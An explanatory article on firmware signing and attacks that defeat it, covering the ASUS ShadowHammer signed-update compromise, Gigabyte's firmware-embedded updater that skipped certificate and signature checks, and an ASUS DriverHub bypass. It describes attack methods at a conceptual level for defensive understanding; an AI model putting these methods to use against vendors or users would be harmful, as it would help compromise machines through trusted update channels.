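# Leaked firmware signing keys and signed-update attacks on hardware vendors

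## How firmware signing works and what a signature proves

Firmware is software that is stored on a hardware component and starts or runs it, below the level of the operating system. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that almost all electronic devices contain firmware, which stays in memory when the power is off. Vendors release new versions to fix faults and close security holes. If a device installed any update file it received, anyone who could send it a file could take control of it, so vendors sign their firmware. They use a private signing key to create a digital signature and attach it to the firmware, and the device accepts only files whose signature verifies.

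Attackers have got past firmware signing by stealing signing keys and by carrying out signed-update attacks, in which malicious code with a valid signature reaches customers through the vendor's own update process. Researchers have also found products that trusted keys anyone could obtain, and products whose signature checks did not work. Operators of AI servers rely on firmware signing for many components in each machine, as one server's parts list shows.

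### The firmware in one GPU server

The DGX B200 is an AI server that NVIDIA sells with eight of its B200 GPUs. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, from July 2026, has 25 entries in its tables of component versions (some are alternatives, such as different models of drive) and names eight outside companies as makers of parts. An older list, NVIDIA's *Version 25.02.5*, also includes the network cards. Grouped by job, the parts are these:

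| Part | What it does | Named maker | Likely signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UEFI firmware | Starts the main processors and hands over to the operating system | None | NVIDIA |
| BMC | Manages the server remotely | None | NVIDIA |
| External root-of-trust chips | Check other components' firmware | None | NVIDIA |
| GPUs and NVSwitch chips | Compute, and carry data between GPUs | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 cards | Connect the server to the cluster and to storage | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
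| Ethernet adapters | Ordinary networking | Intel | Intel |
| PCIe switches and retimers | Route and refresh signals between processors, GPUs and cards | Broadcom, Astera Labs | Part maker, if anyone |
| Drives | Store data | Samsung, Micron, Kioxia | Drive maker |
| Power supplies | Supply power | Delta, LiteOn | Unclear |
| Programmable logic chips | Board-level control, such as the order in which parts receive power | None | Unclear |
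| TPM | Stores keys and records of what the server booted | None | Chip maker |

The last column is mostly inferred from who makes or sells the part. BlueField cards are an exception, because NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes them as shipping with firmware signed with NVIDIA's keys. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on hardware-based guarantees for AI chips, states that devices with secure boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and that several manufacturers make the components on a single accelerator. For the drives and power supplies, NVIDIA's list gives a maker and a version number but no information about keys. NVIDIA's *Security*, a page of the server's manual, describes a "Secure Flash" feature that keeps unsigned images off the system. The page doesn't give details for each part, so an operator would have to ask whose key protects a power supply.

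The count of 25 is probably low. Regenscheid (2017) wrote in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a NIST draft, that one system may contain tens or hundreds of microcontrollers with programmable firmware. The minor entries in the table matter because the draft describes storage controllers, network controllers and graphics processors as highly privileged, and malicious firmware on a drive or network card is in the path of the data.

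The BMC, or baseboard management controller, is a small separate computer on the server board. According to CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, it runs separately from the operating system and the other firmware, so administrators can control a machine remotely even when it is shut down. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* explains how to install firmware on the server's other components through the BMC's network interface, without involving the operating system. NSA (2023) warned that an attacker who controls a BMC could switch off security features such as Secure Boot, alter data on attached drives and spread malicious code across a network.

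### Hashing, signing and verifying

Signing begins with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-384, which NVIDIA uses to measure firmware, always produces 384 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces a very different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash, so the hash can be used in place of the file.

The signer holds a pair of mathematically linked keys, a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*. For a firmware image *m* and a hash function *H*, the signer computes

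$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, H(m))$$

and ships *s* along with the image. A device that receives an image *m′* hashes it and computes Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m′*), *s*), which succeeds only if *m′* is the file that the signer signed and *pk* matches the private key. The public key can check signatures but can't make them. A vendor can put it in millions of devices, and an attacker who reads it out of one gains nothing.

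Signing rarely fails because of the mathematics. *Security Considerations for Code Signing*, a white paper by NIST and NSA staff (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), divides the work among a developer who writes the code, a signer who manages the keys and a verifier that checks the signature. With firmware, one company usually controls all three. In the paper's workflow, developers submit a finished build, one or more approvers examine it, and a signing system checks the approvals before it applies the production key. That key should be kept in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without releasing the key. During development the company may sign builds with test keys, which products in the field should never accept.

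The verifier can check an image when someone installs it and again each time the machine starts. Checking only at installation does not protect against an attacker who bypasses the installer by writing directly to the flash memory chip.

### From power-on to the operating system

Checking firmware at every start requires a chain in which each piece verifies the next before running it. Designs differ, but in a GPU server with Intel processors and a separate root-of-trust chip on the board, the order is roughly as follows.

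1. The root-of-trust chip wakes first. It runs a boot ROM, code that the factory fixed in the silicon, and the ROM verifies the chip's own firmware. Nothing verifies the ROM.
2. The chip verifies the firmware of the BMC and the UEFI firmware. It holds both the BMC and the main processors in reset until their firmware passes.
3. The main processor makes a check of its own. Boot Guard, Intel's mechanism, verifies the first part of the UEFI firmware against a key hash burned into the hardware.
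4. That first part verifies the rest of the UEFI firmware.
5. Under Secure Boot, the UEFI firmware verifies the boot loader, and the boot loader verifies the core of the operating system.
6. The GPUs, network cards and drives meanwhile start from their own firmware and, if their makers built them for it, run chains of their own.

Steps 2 and 3 overlap only partly. *Project Cerberus*, which describes one root-of-trust chip design, notes that Boot Guard covers only the host system's firmware, while a dedicated chip can also cover the BMC.

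A BlueField network card uses one form of the chain in step 6. Its ROM reads a public key from memory outside the chip, hashes it, and compares the result with a hash stored in the chip's e-fuses, tiny links that a factory can set only once. If the hashes match, the ROM uses the key to verify the first code it loads, and that code verifies what loads next.

The ROM in step 1 is the root of trust, the first component in the chain, on which all the later ones depend. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *MJOLNIR*, point out that a flaw in a boot ROM stays in every device already shipped, because no update can reach it. They used AI agents to search three open-source root-of-trust projects and found 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs that the projects' maintainers confirmed. That count covers updatable firmware and hardware designs as well as ROM code, and some of the bugs are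 missing extra defences whose absence would help only an attacker who had some further capability.

### Trust that software can withdraw and trust that it can't

Step 3 and step 5 rest on different kinds of trust, and the difference decides how bad a leaked key is.

To check a program, such as a vendor's updater, an operating system relies on a code-signing certificate. This is a statement, signed by a certification authority, that ties the vendor's public key to the vendor's name. A certification authority is a company that checks identities. The operating system follows the signatures from the program to the certificate and then to the authority's key, which it already stores. If a thief gets the vendor's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, and the maker of the operating system can send an update that blocks it. Revocation tells devices to stop accepting a key, certificate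 or signed file that they used to accept, and it works only on devices that receive that instruction.

Time stamps also complicate revocation. Many signatures carry one from an independent service so that old programs keep working after a certificate expires. Cooper and colleagues explain in the white paper that a verifier can then keep accepting a signature made while the key was still good, even if the key leaked later. That makes sense for legitimate old software, but whoever revokes the certificate has to work out when the key was stolen.

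No authority certifies a key hash stored in fuses, and software can't change it. An attacker who has taken over everything else on the machine still can't substitute their own key, but the vendor can't replace the key either. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise against permanent keys at the top of a chain, since a leak would leave the device exposed with no remedy. They prefer that the top key only certify the lower keys used for daily signing, so that the vendor can recover from losing one of those.

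Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, scanned firmware images collected by Binarly, a firmware security company, for Boot Guard keys that had leaked in 2022 and 2023. They found that images released in 2025 still used those keys. Their explanation is that the hash in the hardware can't easily be replaced, so a vendor that wants old machines to accept new firmware has to keep signing with the leaked key.

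Secure Boot falls between the two, because its lists of approved keys are stored in rewritable memory. NVIDIA's July 2026 release for the DGX B200 added a newer Microsoft key to those lists, a change NVIDIA authorised with its master key.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone able to use the private key signed these exact bytes. Cooper and colleagues make a slightly stronger claim in the white paper, that verification assures the recipient that the code came from the source that signed it. The two claims are equivalent when a vendor fully controls its key, but in most of the cases relevant here the vendor did not.

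A signature doesn't prove that the vendor meant to sign the code. If an intruder plants code before the signing step, it gets a valid signature. NIST's January 2018 white paper claims at the end that signing gives assurance against tampering during development, build, distribution and maintenance. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), NIST's summary of the white paper four months later, mentions only distribution and maintenance. The narrower claim is correct, because a signature protects a file only after the file is signed.

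A signature also doesn't prove that the code is safe, because vendors often sign firmware containing bugs they don't know about. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and developed nine working exploits.

A signature doesn't prove that the code is current. The signature on a three-year-old image verifies as well today as it did on release. This allows rollback, in which an attacker installs an older, validly signed version to bring back a flaw the vendor has since fixed. Vendors can prevent this by including a version number in the signed data and having the device reject anything below a minimum version. Petrie and Aarne describe a design in which the device keeps that minimum in secure memory. A vendor has to choose to build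 this protection, and it prevents operators from returning to an old version when a new one has problems.

Attestation addresses a separate problem, which is that the operator can't watch the checks happen inside the machine. As the device boots, it records a hash of each piece of firmware. On request, it signs those hashes with its own key and sends them out. The requester includes a fresh random number in each request so that a compromised device can't replay an old report. The requester then compares the hashes with reference measurements, which are the hashes that correct firmware should produce.

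For one of NVIDIA's switch trays, which link GPUs across a rack, NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists reports on the BMC, the UEFI firmware, a programmable logic chip (an FPGA), the switch chips and the operating system's boot loaders. NVIDIA's update instructions for such a tray also cover four smaller logic chips that aren't on the attestation list. NVIDIA issues the certificates that authenticate the reporting keys and, according to its *SPDM Reference Measurements*, also supplies the reference measurements. A match between the reports and those measurements shows that the tray runs what NVIDIA published, but the hashes would also match if an intruder had got malicious code into an official release.

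### How the safeguard fails

The white paper lists five threats to a vendor's signing system, including theft of the key and the signing of malicious code. A list for firmware also has to take in the device that does the checking. Six kinds of failure account for the cases:

- Someone steals or leaks the signing key. The thief can then sign anything, on their own computer, and the vendor sees nothing. Matrosov and Pagani describe private keys that came out in a ransomware gang's haul from the hardware maker MSI, and others that turned up inside a firmware update package for Clevo laptops.
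- Someone misuses the signing system while the key stays where it belongs. An intruder or an insider gets malicious code into the queue, or an approver makes a mistake, and the vendor's own equipment signs it. Locking the key in a hardware module doesn't help here.
- The key was never secret. Manufacturers have shipped computers that trusted a test key whose name included the words "DO NOT TRUST", and AMD processors relied on an example key printed in a NIST publication.
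- The check is faulty. The device does verify a signature, but a mistake in the logic lets it approve one thing and run another, for instance because the image changes between the check and its use. An attacker with physical access can sometimes make a sound check fail as well, by disturbing the chip's voltage at the moment of verification.
- The check is missing. An updater fetches a file and installs it, and no step in between asks who signed it. The vendor may have signed the file correctly, which makes no difference if nothing looks.
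- The signed code has a known flaw. In 2025 Binarly found a vulnerable boot module with a genuine Microsoft signature, which many computers would run because they trust the key behind it. An attacker can bring such a module along to a machine that never had it. The key is safe and the check works as designed, so the module keeps running until revocation reaches that particular machine.

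## The ASUS update compromise known as ShadowHammer

Between June and November 2018, attackers used ASUS's own update service to send malware to owners of ASUS computers, in files with a valid ASUS signature. ASUS, a Taiwanese hardware maker, ranked fifth in the world by number of PCs sold in 2017. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky found the attack in January 2019. It published its first post, *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), on 25 March and a technical report (Kaspersky, 2019) in April.

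The attackers delivered malware through ASUS Live Update, which came preinstalled on most ASUS computers and installs drivers, applications and UEFI firmware. The malware that researchers recovered was a Windows program, not firmware, and Kaspersky does not describe any altered firmware on victims' machines.

### From an old ASUS program to a chosen computer

The attackers started with a real ASUS updater program from March 2015. Kaspersky's researchers found the clean original, so they could see what had changed. The attackers had overwritten parts of the file with their own code and kept its size the same. In the earlier versions, their code replaced the program's main function. Some time between the end of July and September 2018, they moved it to a routine that runs when the program exits and encrypted more of it, probably to avoid detection. It is still unclear why they chose a three-year-old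 program.

These changes broke the program's original signature, so the attackers obtained a new one in the name of ASUSTeK Computer Inc. Kaspersky traced the altered packages to two of ASUS's official update servers, where customers' computers normally got their updates. Some vendors' updaters don't check signatures at all, but even a working check would have accepted these files.

The malware checked whether it was on a targeted computer. Every network adapter has a MAC address, a 48-bit number that is normally unique to it. The malware hashed the MAC address of every adapter in the computer and compared the results with a built-in table of hashes. In the sample that Kaspersky describes most fully, the table had 55 entries.

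If an address matched, the malware contacted a server that the attackers controlled, under a name that resembled an ASUS support site. It sent the matching hash to identify the target and was designed to receive a second piece of malware and run it directly in memory. If nothing matched, it wrote a small settings file containing dates one week ahead and did nothing else.

This made the attack very hard to notice. Many organisations test an update on a spare machine before installing it everywhere, but with ShadowHammer, that machine would have shown almost nothing unless its network card was on the list.

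Storing hashes instead of addresses hid the targets from a casual reader, but only weakly. The first half of a MAC address identifies the manufacturer, which leaves

$$2^{24} \approx 16.8 \text{ million}$$

possible addresses for each manufacturer's prefix. A computer can hash all of those quickly and look for matches. Kaspersky recovered every address in the tables it had collected, more than 600 in all.

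Some of the addresses on the list show how much the attackers already knew. One belongs to a virtual adapter created by VMware's software and is the same for everyone with a certain version of that software. Another is shared by all owners of one model of Huawei USB modem. To avoid hitting the wrong people, the attackers paired such an address with a second one from the target's real network card. CERT-EU's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), an advisory from the computer security team of the EU institutions, concluded that the attackers either knew their targets beforehand or built the list quickly as they went. Kaspersky could not establish where they got the addresses or who the targets were.

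The second stage is also missing from the public record. The attackers' server was already offline when Symantec examined the malware for *ASUS Software Updates Used for Supply Chain Attacks*. Kaspersky describes how the second stage would have arrived but not what it did.

That gap leaves room for speculation about firmware. The attackers had the use of Live Update for about five months, and it routinely installed firmware, so a second stage on a chosen laptop might have been able to start a firmware update. The laptop might still have rejected altered firmware, because a motherboard that checks its firmware doesn't rely on the certificates that Windows uses, and nothing published about ShadowHammer suggests that ASUS's firmware keys leaked.

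### How many computers received it

The day after the attack became public, ASUS (2019) acknowledged "a sophisticated attack on our Live Update servers". It said the attack affected "a small number of devices" and targeted a very small group of users. According to BleepingComputer's *ASUS Admits Its Live Update Utility Was Backdoored by APT Group*, ASUS also said that only the notebook version of Live Update was affected.

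The published figures are much larger, but they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | Different malicious samples collected | Kaspersky |
| 14 | Different target tables in those samples, with 8 to 307 entries each | Kaspersky |
| Over 600 | Different MAC addresses in the tables | Kaspersky |
| Over 57,000 | Kaspersky users who downloaded and installed an altered updater | Kaspersky |
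| At least 13,000 | Symantec customers' computers that received one | Symantec |
| Up to 500,000 | Estimate of all affected systems | Symantec |
| Over 1 million | Estimate of all affected users | Kaspersky |

The counts of 57,000 and 13,000 are the firmest evidence of scale, because each company saw the files on its own customers' machines. Together they come to about 70,000, or slightly fewer if some people ran both products. The two larger figures are extrapolations. Kaspersky wrote that it could not calculate a total from its own data and that the attack was "possibly" affecting over a million people. CERT-EU attributes its figure of roughly 500,000 to researchers, so it isn't a separate count. A total in the hundreds of thousands seems likely, since most PC owners use neither company's products.

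ASUS's "small number" could refer to the computers the attackers were targeting, but not to those that installed the altered updater. Six hundred addresses among 500,000 to a million machines is about one in 800 to one in 1,700. This ratio is approximate because a single computer can account for two addresses on the list, and there may be undiscovered samples with other tables.

The recipients' locations are even less certain. MCPmag's *Asus Supply Chain Attack* (2019) reported that most were in Russia, followed by Germany, France, Italy and the United States. Those figures come from Kaspersky's customers, and Kaspersky cautioned that they largely reflect where its customers live. It expected the real distribution to follow that of ASUS owners.

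### How the attackers obtained the signature

Kaspersky did not have a definite answer to this, but it published several clues.

The attackers used two ASUS certificates, one after the other. The first was valid from July 2015 until 1 August 2018, midway through the operation. None of the malicious files carried a time stamp, and Kaspersky suspected that the attackers wanted to hide when they had signed them. Without a time stamp, Windows can't tell that a file was signed before the certificate expired, so the files signed with the first certificate would have stopped verifying in August. The attackers then needed the second certificate. Since they were able to use it, either they already held both keys by the summer, or they still had access to ASUS's systems when the new certificate came into use.

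Both certificates used to sign the malicious files were ordinary ones. ASUS had signed the legitimate files that Kaspersky used for comparison with an extended validation certificate. These certificates require stricter checks on the company and have hardware requirements for the private key. On 1 February 2019, ASUS gave Kaspersky an archive of all its Live Update releases since the start of 2018. None of them contained the malware, and they were signed with different certificates than the malicious files.

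Kaspersky inferred that the attackers could not reach the production device that held the stricter certificate's key. It thought they had most likely either copied the two ordinary certificates or misused a machine on ASUS's network that had them installed. (To be of use, a copy would have had to include the private keys.)

The published evidence fits both a copied signing key and the use of a signing machine inside ASUS. The difference would have mattered to the company because it would have had no record of files signed elsewhere with a copied key. An intruder who depended on the company's machine might have left traces in its logs, and would have lost the ability to sign when ASUS disconnected it. The missing time stamps don't show which method was used, because anyone who signs a file can leave the time stamp out.

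Under either explanation, ASUS seems to have kept the stricter certificate's better-protected key from the attackers, but customers still got malware. The attackers didn't need that key because Windows also accepted signatures from the ordinary certificates. An updater that accepted only the stricter certificate would have refused the altered files.

It's also unclear how the attackers first got into ASUS. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky suggested one possible route in a Motherboard interview quoted in HUP's *Hijacked ASUS Software Updates*. Intruders had earlier put malware into CCleaner, a popular clean-up program for Windows, and ASUS was among their main targets. Raiu thought they might have entered ASUS's network through that attack and stayed there.

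### Why ASUS kept using a compromised certificate

Kaspersky met ASUS in person on 31 January 2019, two days after finding the malware. ASUS responded quickly, and the two companies confirmed that the attack was no longer active. But according to Motherboard, Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky said that ASUS at first denied that its server had been compromised, although the download path of the malicious files led back to it. ASUS acknowledged the compromise in its public statement in March.

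The certificates were harder to deal with than the servers. ASUS had used the same two certificates to sign at least 3,000 legitimate files, including its GPU Tweak and PC Link programs. Revoking the certificates could have made Windows treat ordinary ASUS software on customers' computers as untrusted. ASUS would have had to re-sign its current programs and distribute them to everyone who needed them. Vendors face the same problem whenever thieves steal a certificate that has been used to sign many legitimate files, as later happened to NVIDIA.

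Time stamps might have made revocation less disruptive, since a verifier can keep accepting files with a trusted time stamp from before the theft. The known malicious files had no time stamps, so it would have rejected them. But Kaspersky could not date the theft, and it did not know how many other malicious files the attackers had signed.

Kaspersky believed ASUS had to revoke the certificates regardless. A month after ASUS learned of the problem, it was still signing newly released software with one of them, and Kaspersky had to alert it again. Each new release signed with that certificate added to the files that revocation would later break. A customer who blocked the certificate because of the attack would also have blocked current ASUS software.

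ASUS fixed Live Update in version 3.6.8. The company said it had added several ways of verifying updates, strengthened its servers and introduced better end-to-end encryption. It did not explain how the new verification worked. Encryption between server and customer would not by itself have stopped ShadowHammer, because customers downloaded the altered files from ASUS's own server.

### Other companies, and inspection after signing

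While looking for similar malware, Kaspersky found signed, infected programs from three other Asian companies. Electronics Extreme and Innovative Extremist, both from Thailand, had signed versions of the zombie game *Infestation: Survivor Stories*. Zepetto, from South Korea, had developed the shooting game *PointBlank*. The security company ESET was investigating in parallel and published some of the details in March 2019.

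At ASUS the attackers patched a finished program from 2015, but the infected games were recent, and the malicious code looked as if it had been added while the companies were building them. Kaspersky found a likely mechanism in an altered copy of Microsoft's linker, the tool that joins pieces of compiled code into a finished program. The altered linker swapped in a malicious version of a standard library, but only when it built one particular program. A company using that linker could have reviewed all of its source code, found nothing wrong, and then signed an infected game. Kaspersky could not tell whether a developer had installed the altered linker by mistake or the attackers had put it there after breaking in.

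The malware in the games was also less selective. It sent details of the computer to the attackers and waited for commands, such as one to download and run another program. It didn't run if it found certain analysis tools open or if the system language was Russian or Simplified Chinese.

*More Attacks against Computer Automatic Update Systems* (Schneier, 2019) counts six companies besides ASUS in the same operation. Three of them were a game company, a conglomerate and a pharmaceutical company, all in South Korea. Kaspersky identified these three because their servers responded to a related piece of malware, which indicates a break-in but doesn't show that they shipped infected software.

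There is fairly good evidence that one group was behind these attacks. The ASUS malware and the games used a similar algorithm for finding Windows functions, and both called the same networking library in an unusual way. Investigators also found a new version of ShadowPad, a backdoor that Kaspersky had reported in 2017, on the internal network of one of the breached companies. Kaspersky linked ShadowHammer to the group behind the earlier ShadowPad attack, which Microsoft calls BARIUM, but said it could not make a precise attribution.

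In Motherboard's report on the attack, quoted in Techdirt's *Asus Goes Mute As Hackers Covertly Install Backdoors Using Company Software Update*, Kamluk said that trust in vendor names and signatures "cannot guarantee that you are safe from malware". Kaspersky did not want people to stop trusting signatures, but it advised vendors to add a production step that checks software for injected malware again after signing.

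This advice is sensible for the game companies. The malicious code was in the finished program, so they might have found it by inspecting that program, but not by inspecting the source code. For ASUS, the result would have depended on where the company inspected its files. The archive of official releases was clean, which suggests that the altered updater never went through the normal release process. A check at the end of that process would have missed a file that someone had signed separately and placed on the update server.

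To catch the attack, ASUS would have had to compare the files on its update server with a list of the files it had released. This check wouldn't have depended on recognising malware, which security products had failed to do for months. Kaspersky attributes the delay in detection partly to the files' valid signatures.

Some customers may have noticed the attack while it was going on. In June 2018 a Reddit user posted a picture of an "ASUS Critical Update" with no name or version number. Others in the discussion sent a file to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, but they seem to have sent the genuine Live Update program instead of the file it had downloaded, so the scan could not have told them much. In September another user described a nameless critical update with a release date of March 2015, and ASUS's American account suggested a virus scan. Kaspersky could not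 confirm that either user had received the malware, but the 2015 date is consistent with the attack.

### The 2025 vulnerability record

On 17 December 2025, seven years after the ShadowHammer attack, ASUS published a record for it, CVE-2025-59374, in the CVE catalogue, a public list of security flaws that the American non-profit MITRE operates. CISA added the entry to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list the same day. US civilian agencies must fix or remove whatever is on that list by a set date, which for this entry is 7 January 2026, according to the vulnerability database GCVE.

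Some coverage sounded as if a new attack was under way. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns of Exploited Flaw in Asus Update Tool* reported that hackers "have been exploiting" the flaw, although it later explained that the warning referred to ShadowHammer. Malwarebytes' *CISA warns ASUS Live Update backdoor is still exploitable, seven years on* (2025) treated the listing as a strong sign of ongoing exploitation.

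The listing records the 2018 attack. In the entry published by MITRE (2025), ASUS describes copies of Live Update that were altered in a supply chain compromise and acted only on devices meeting certain conditions. The entry links to only one vendor document, ASUS's statement from March 2019. CISA added a note marking exploitation as "active", which probably caused the confusion. But CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, which sets the rules for the list, treats "active exploitation" and "exploited" as synonyms, so an attack from 2018 qualifies.

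Those rules also require a CVE number, and ASUS did not reserve one until September 2025. CISA had known about the exploitation since at least 2019, when its *ASUS Releases Security Update for Live Update Software* told users that attackers had exploited the problem in the wild. The notes to the new listing, as GCVE reproduces them, refer to an ASUS support page but not to any new incident.

"Still exploitable" is true in a narrow sense. A surviving copy of the 2018 malware on a targeted laptop would still try to contact the attackers' server, and anyone who took control of that server's domain name could in principle respond. Malwarebytes doesn't report that this has happened. It notes that ASUS, MITRE and CISA never explained the timing of the entry, and suspects a link to the end of support for Live Update.

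ASUS has given two dates for the end of support. In the MITRE entry, the company says support ended in October 2021. On its support page, *How do I ensure that my device has the latest and safest*, it writes that it "announced end of support" on 4 December 2025. Most likely, support ended on the first date and ASUS told the public on the second, since the support page dates only the announcement, but ASUS hasn't confirmed this. Either way, support had ended by the time the entry came out.

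The version numbers also differ, but this is easier to explain. The MITRE entry lists versions before 3.6.6 as affected, which agrees with Kaspersky's first post, where the highest-numbered malicious package has a name ending in 365. ASUS recommends at least version 3.6.8, which has the extra verification.

In its listing, CISA tells owners to stop using the updater, but ASUS says they can keep using it and gives 3.6.15 as the final version. Removing it is safer for anyone with an alternative, and on newer laptops ASUS has already moved the updater's functions into another program, MyASUS.

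## Vendor updaters that download code without proper checks

The ShadowHammer attackers had to get into ASUS's update servers and obtain an ASUS signature. Some vendors have built updaters that an attacker could exploit without doing either. An updater runs what it downloads with extensive rights over the machine, so it has to verify that the program came from the vendor. It can do this by checking the server's identity and the file's signature. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and servers, put an updater that performed neither check properly into the UEFI firmware of hundreds of motherboard models.

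### How Gigabyte's firmware installed a Windows program

Eclypsium, a firmware security company, found the updater in 2023 after its scanning product flagged Gigabyte computers for behaving as if they had malware in their firmware. According to Eclypsium's *Supply Chain Risk from Gigabyte App Center Backdoor*, the firmware wrote a Windows program to the disk during start-up, and that program then downloaded and ran other programs.

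The firmware did this through the Windows Platform Binary Table (WPBT), which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8 in 2012. As the machine starts, the firmware copies a small Windows program into memory and records its location in a table. Windows reads the table, writes the program to its own system folder and runs it early in start-up. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this, because Windows writes the file after unlocking the disk.

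Microsoft intended WPBT for software that has to survive a clean reinstallation of Windows, such as anti-theft tools. Gigabyte used it for App Center, which installs the company's drivers, utilities and UEFI firmware updates. The small program from the firmware unpacked a larger one and registered it as a Windows service, a background program that starts with the machine. If the owner deleted the service, it would have returned after the next restart.

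Windows is supposed to run only signed programs from the firmware, but Eclypsium's *Everyone Gets a Rootkit* (2021) had already found this check weak. The researchers signed a test program with a certificate from Hacking Team, a surveillance software seller, that had been revoked in 2015 after a breach. Windows ran the program anyway. To exploit this, an attacker must first get control of the firmware or find another way to alter the Windows Platform Binary Table (WPBT) in memory. Microsoft advised organisations to use Windows Defender Application Control, which blocks unapproved programs, including those that arrive through the WPBT.

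### Why someone on the network path could substitute the download

Gigabyte's service had three download addresses built in, and its configuration determined which one it used.

One address used plain HTTP, which doesn't let the receiving computer verify who sent a file or whether anyone has changed it. Anyone who controls a router between Gigabyte and the computer can replace the file with a different one.

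The other two addresses used HTTPS, which prevents such a swap if the software uses it correctly. The server presents a certificate, and the computer must check that a trusted authority issued it and that it names the right site. John Loucaides of Eclypsium told The Stack, a technology news site, that Gigabyte's code accepted any certificate without making these checks. An attacker on the network path could therefore have posed as Gigabyte's server using a certificate they had made themselves.

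One of the HTTPS addresses was a bare machine name, such as an office might give a storage device on its own network, rather than a full internet address. Eclypsium pointed out that an attacker on the same local network could have answered requests for that name without interfering with any traffic outside the network.

The service did not check that downloaded files carried Gigabyte's signature. Such a check would have stopped a forged file at any of the three addresses. Sources disagree about whether Windows itself would have blocked an unsigned file. Ducklin wrote in *Researchers claim Windows “backdoor” affects hundreds of Gigabyte motherboards*, an article for the security company Sophos, that Windows would refuse to run an unsigned download but would accept any organisation's signature. Loucaides said that a signature merely lets a program run without a warning, which is closer to how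 Windows treats ordinary programs. Either way, a file signed by another organisation could have run, so an attacker could have used a stolen signing key, which criminals can buy, or sent a genuine, signed administration tool and misused it.

The missing signature check also left customers dependent on the security of Gigabyte's servers. Two ransomware groups broke into the company in August and October 2021. Eclypsium doesn't report that either group reached the download servers, but an intruder who did could have sent customers malware without stealing a signing key.

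### The number of machines and the fix

Eclypsium first listed 271 affected models and later raised the count to 406. The Stack estimated that millions of owners were affected, based on Gigabyte's 2022 shipments of about 1,000 motherboards an hour. That is almost nine million a year, but it includes all of Gigabyte's boards, and the updater ran only if a setting in the firmware menu was on. Eclypsium thought the setting was off by default, although it was on in the machine the company examined. One of Ducklin's readers, who had just built a computer with a Gigabyte board, also found it on from the start. Nobody has published a count of machines on which the updater was active.

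On 1 June 2023, Gigabyte (2023) announced new versions of its UEFI firmware, starting with test releases for some of its more recent boards. The updater now verifies the certificate of the server it connects to and the files it downloads. Loucaides said that the file check looks for Gigabyte's own signature, so the updater would no longer accept another company's.

SecurityWeek's *Gigabyte Rolls Out BIOS Updates to Remove Backdoor From Motherboards* said the updates removed the feature, but Gigabyte's announcement mentions only stricter checks. The updated firmware probably still installs an updater, though a safer one.

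Owners had to install new firmware to get the fix, because the old firmware contained a built-in copy of the faulty updater and would keep reinstalling it. Ducklin noted that an owner who let App Center fetch the new firmware might be relying on the program that needed replacing. Loucaides expected that most people would never install the update. Owners could also avoid the problem by switching off the setting in the firmware menu, and Eclypsium recommended protecting that menu with a password.

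### Whether it was a backdoor

Eclypsium called the updater a backdoor. Ducklin objected that the word suggests a deliberate way in, whereas this looked like a legitimate feature that Gigabyte had implemented badly. Loucaides was less willing to assume an accident, telling The Stack that if he built such a thing on purpose, "it would look exactly like this".

The evidence favours Ducklin. Gigabyte had documented the feature on its website and given owners a menu setting to turn it on or off, which someone hiding a backdoor would be unlikely to do. The internet addresses belonged to Gigabyte, and the company released fixes quickly once Eclypsium reported the problem. But Eclypsium had a reason for the comparison. Several known pieces of firmware malware also place a Windows program on the disk at start-up, and the Russian hacking group Sednit had earlier abused Computrace, a genuine anti-theft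 tool built into many laptops.

Nobody has reported an attack that used the Gigabyte flaw. Eclypsium had not confirmed any exploitation when it published its findings, and SecurityWeek wrote that the feature did not appear to have been exploited.

Attackers do intercept other companies' updates, however. ESET reported that PlushDaemon, a spying group it considers aligned with China, breaks into routers and other network devices and redirects update requests to its own servers. The group has attacked users of popular Chinese programs this way, and its victims since 2019 include a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. Another group, StormBamboo, worked from inside an internet provider. The security company Volexity, quoted by SecurityWeek, found that StormBamboo seemed to pick programs that used insecure connections such as HTTP and didn't properly check their installers' signatures, and Gigabyte's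 updater had both faults.

A third group of attackers gained access to the update traffic of Notepad++, a widely used text editor, through the company that hosted its website. According to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*, the hosting company thought the attackers might have chosen Notepad++ because they knew its updater did not verify updates well enough.

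### ASUS DriverHub and the limits of checking for a vendor's name

Gigabyte's fix relies on checking the vendor's signature. ASUS had a similar check in DriverHub, a program its motherboards offer to install when the owner first starts Windows, but a researcher bypassed that check in 2025.

DriverHub runs in the background without a window of its own and takes instructions from an ASUS website that the owner opens in a browser. In *One-Click RCE in ASUS’s Preinstalled Driver Software*, MrBruh found that the program only checked whether the address of the site giving the instructions contained ASUS's web address, when it should have required an exact match. An attacker could set up a site whose address passed this check, and the owner would only have had to visit it for DriverHub to accept its instructions.

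Such a site could tell DriverHub to update itself with a file the attacker chose. DriverHub ran the file only if ASUS had signed it, but it accepted any program with an ASUS signature, including ones unrelated to DriverHub. One of these was an installer, intentionally signed by ASUS, that reads a settings file and starts whatever program the file names. The settings file was unsigned, so an attacker could supply their own and use the installer to run malware with administrator rights.

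This weakens the assurance that a vendor's signature gives. A company like ASUS has signed thousands of programs, and some of them can run other code. An updater would be safer if it accepted only files that were signed for the product it updates and were no older than the installed version.

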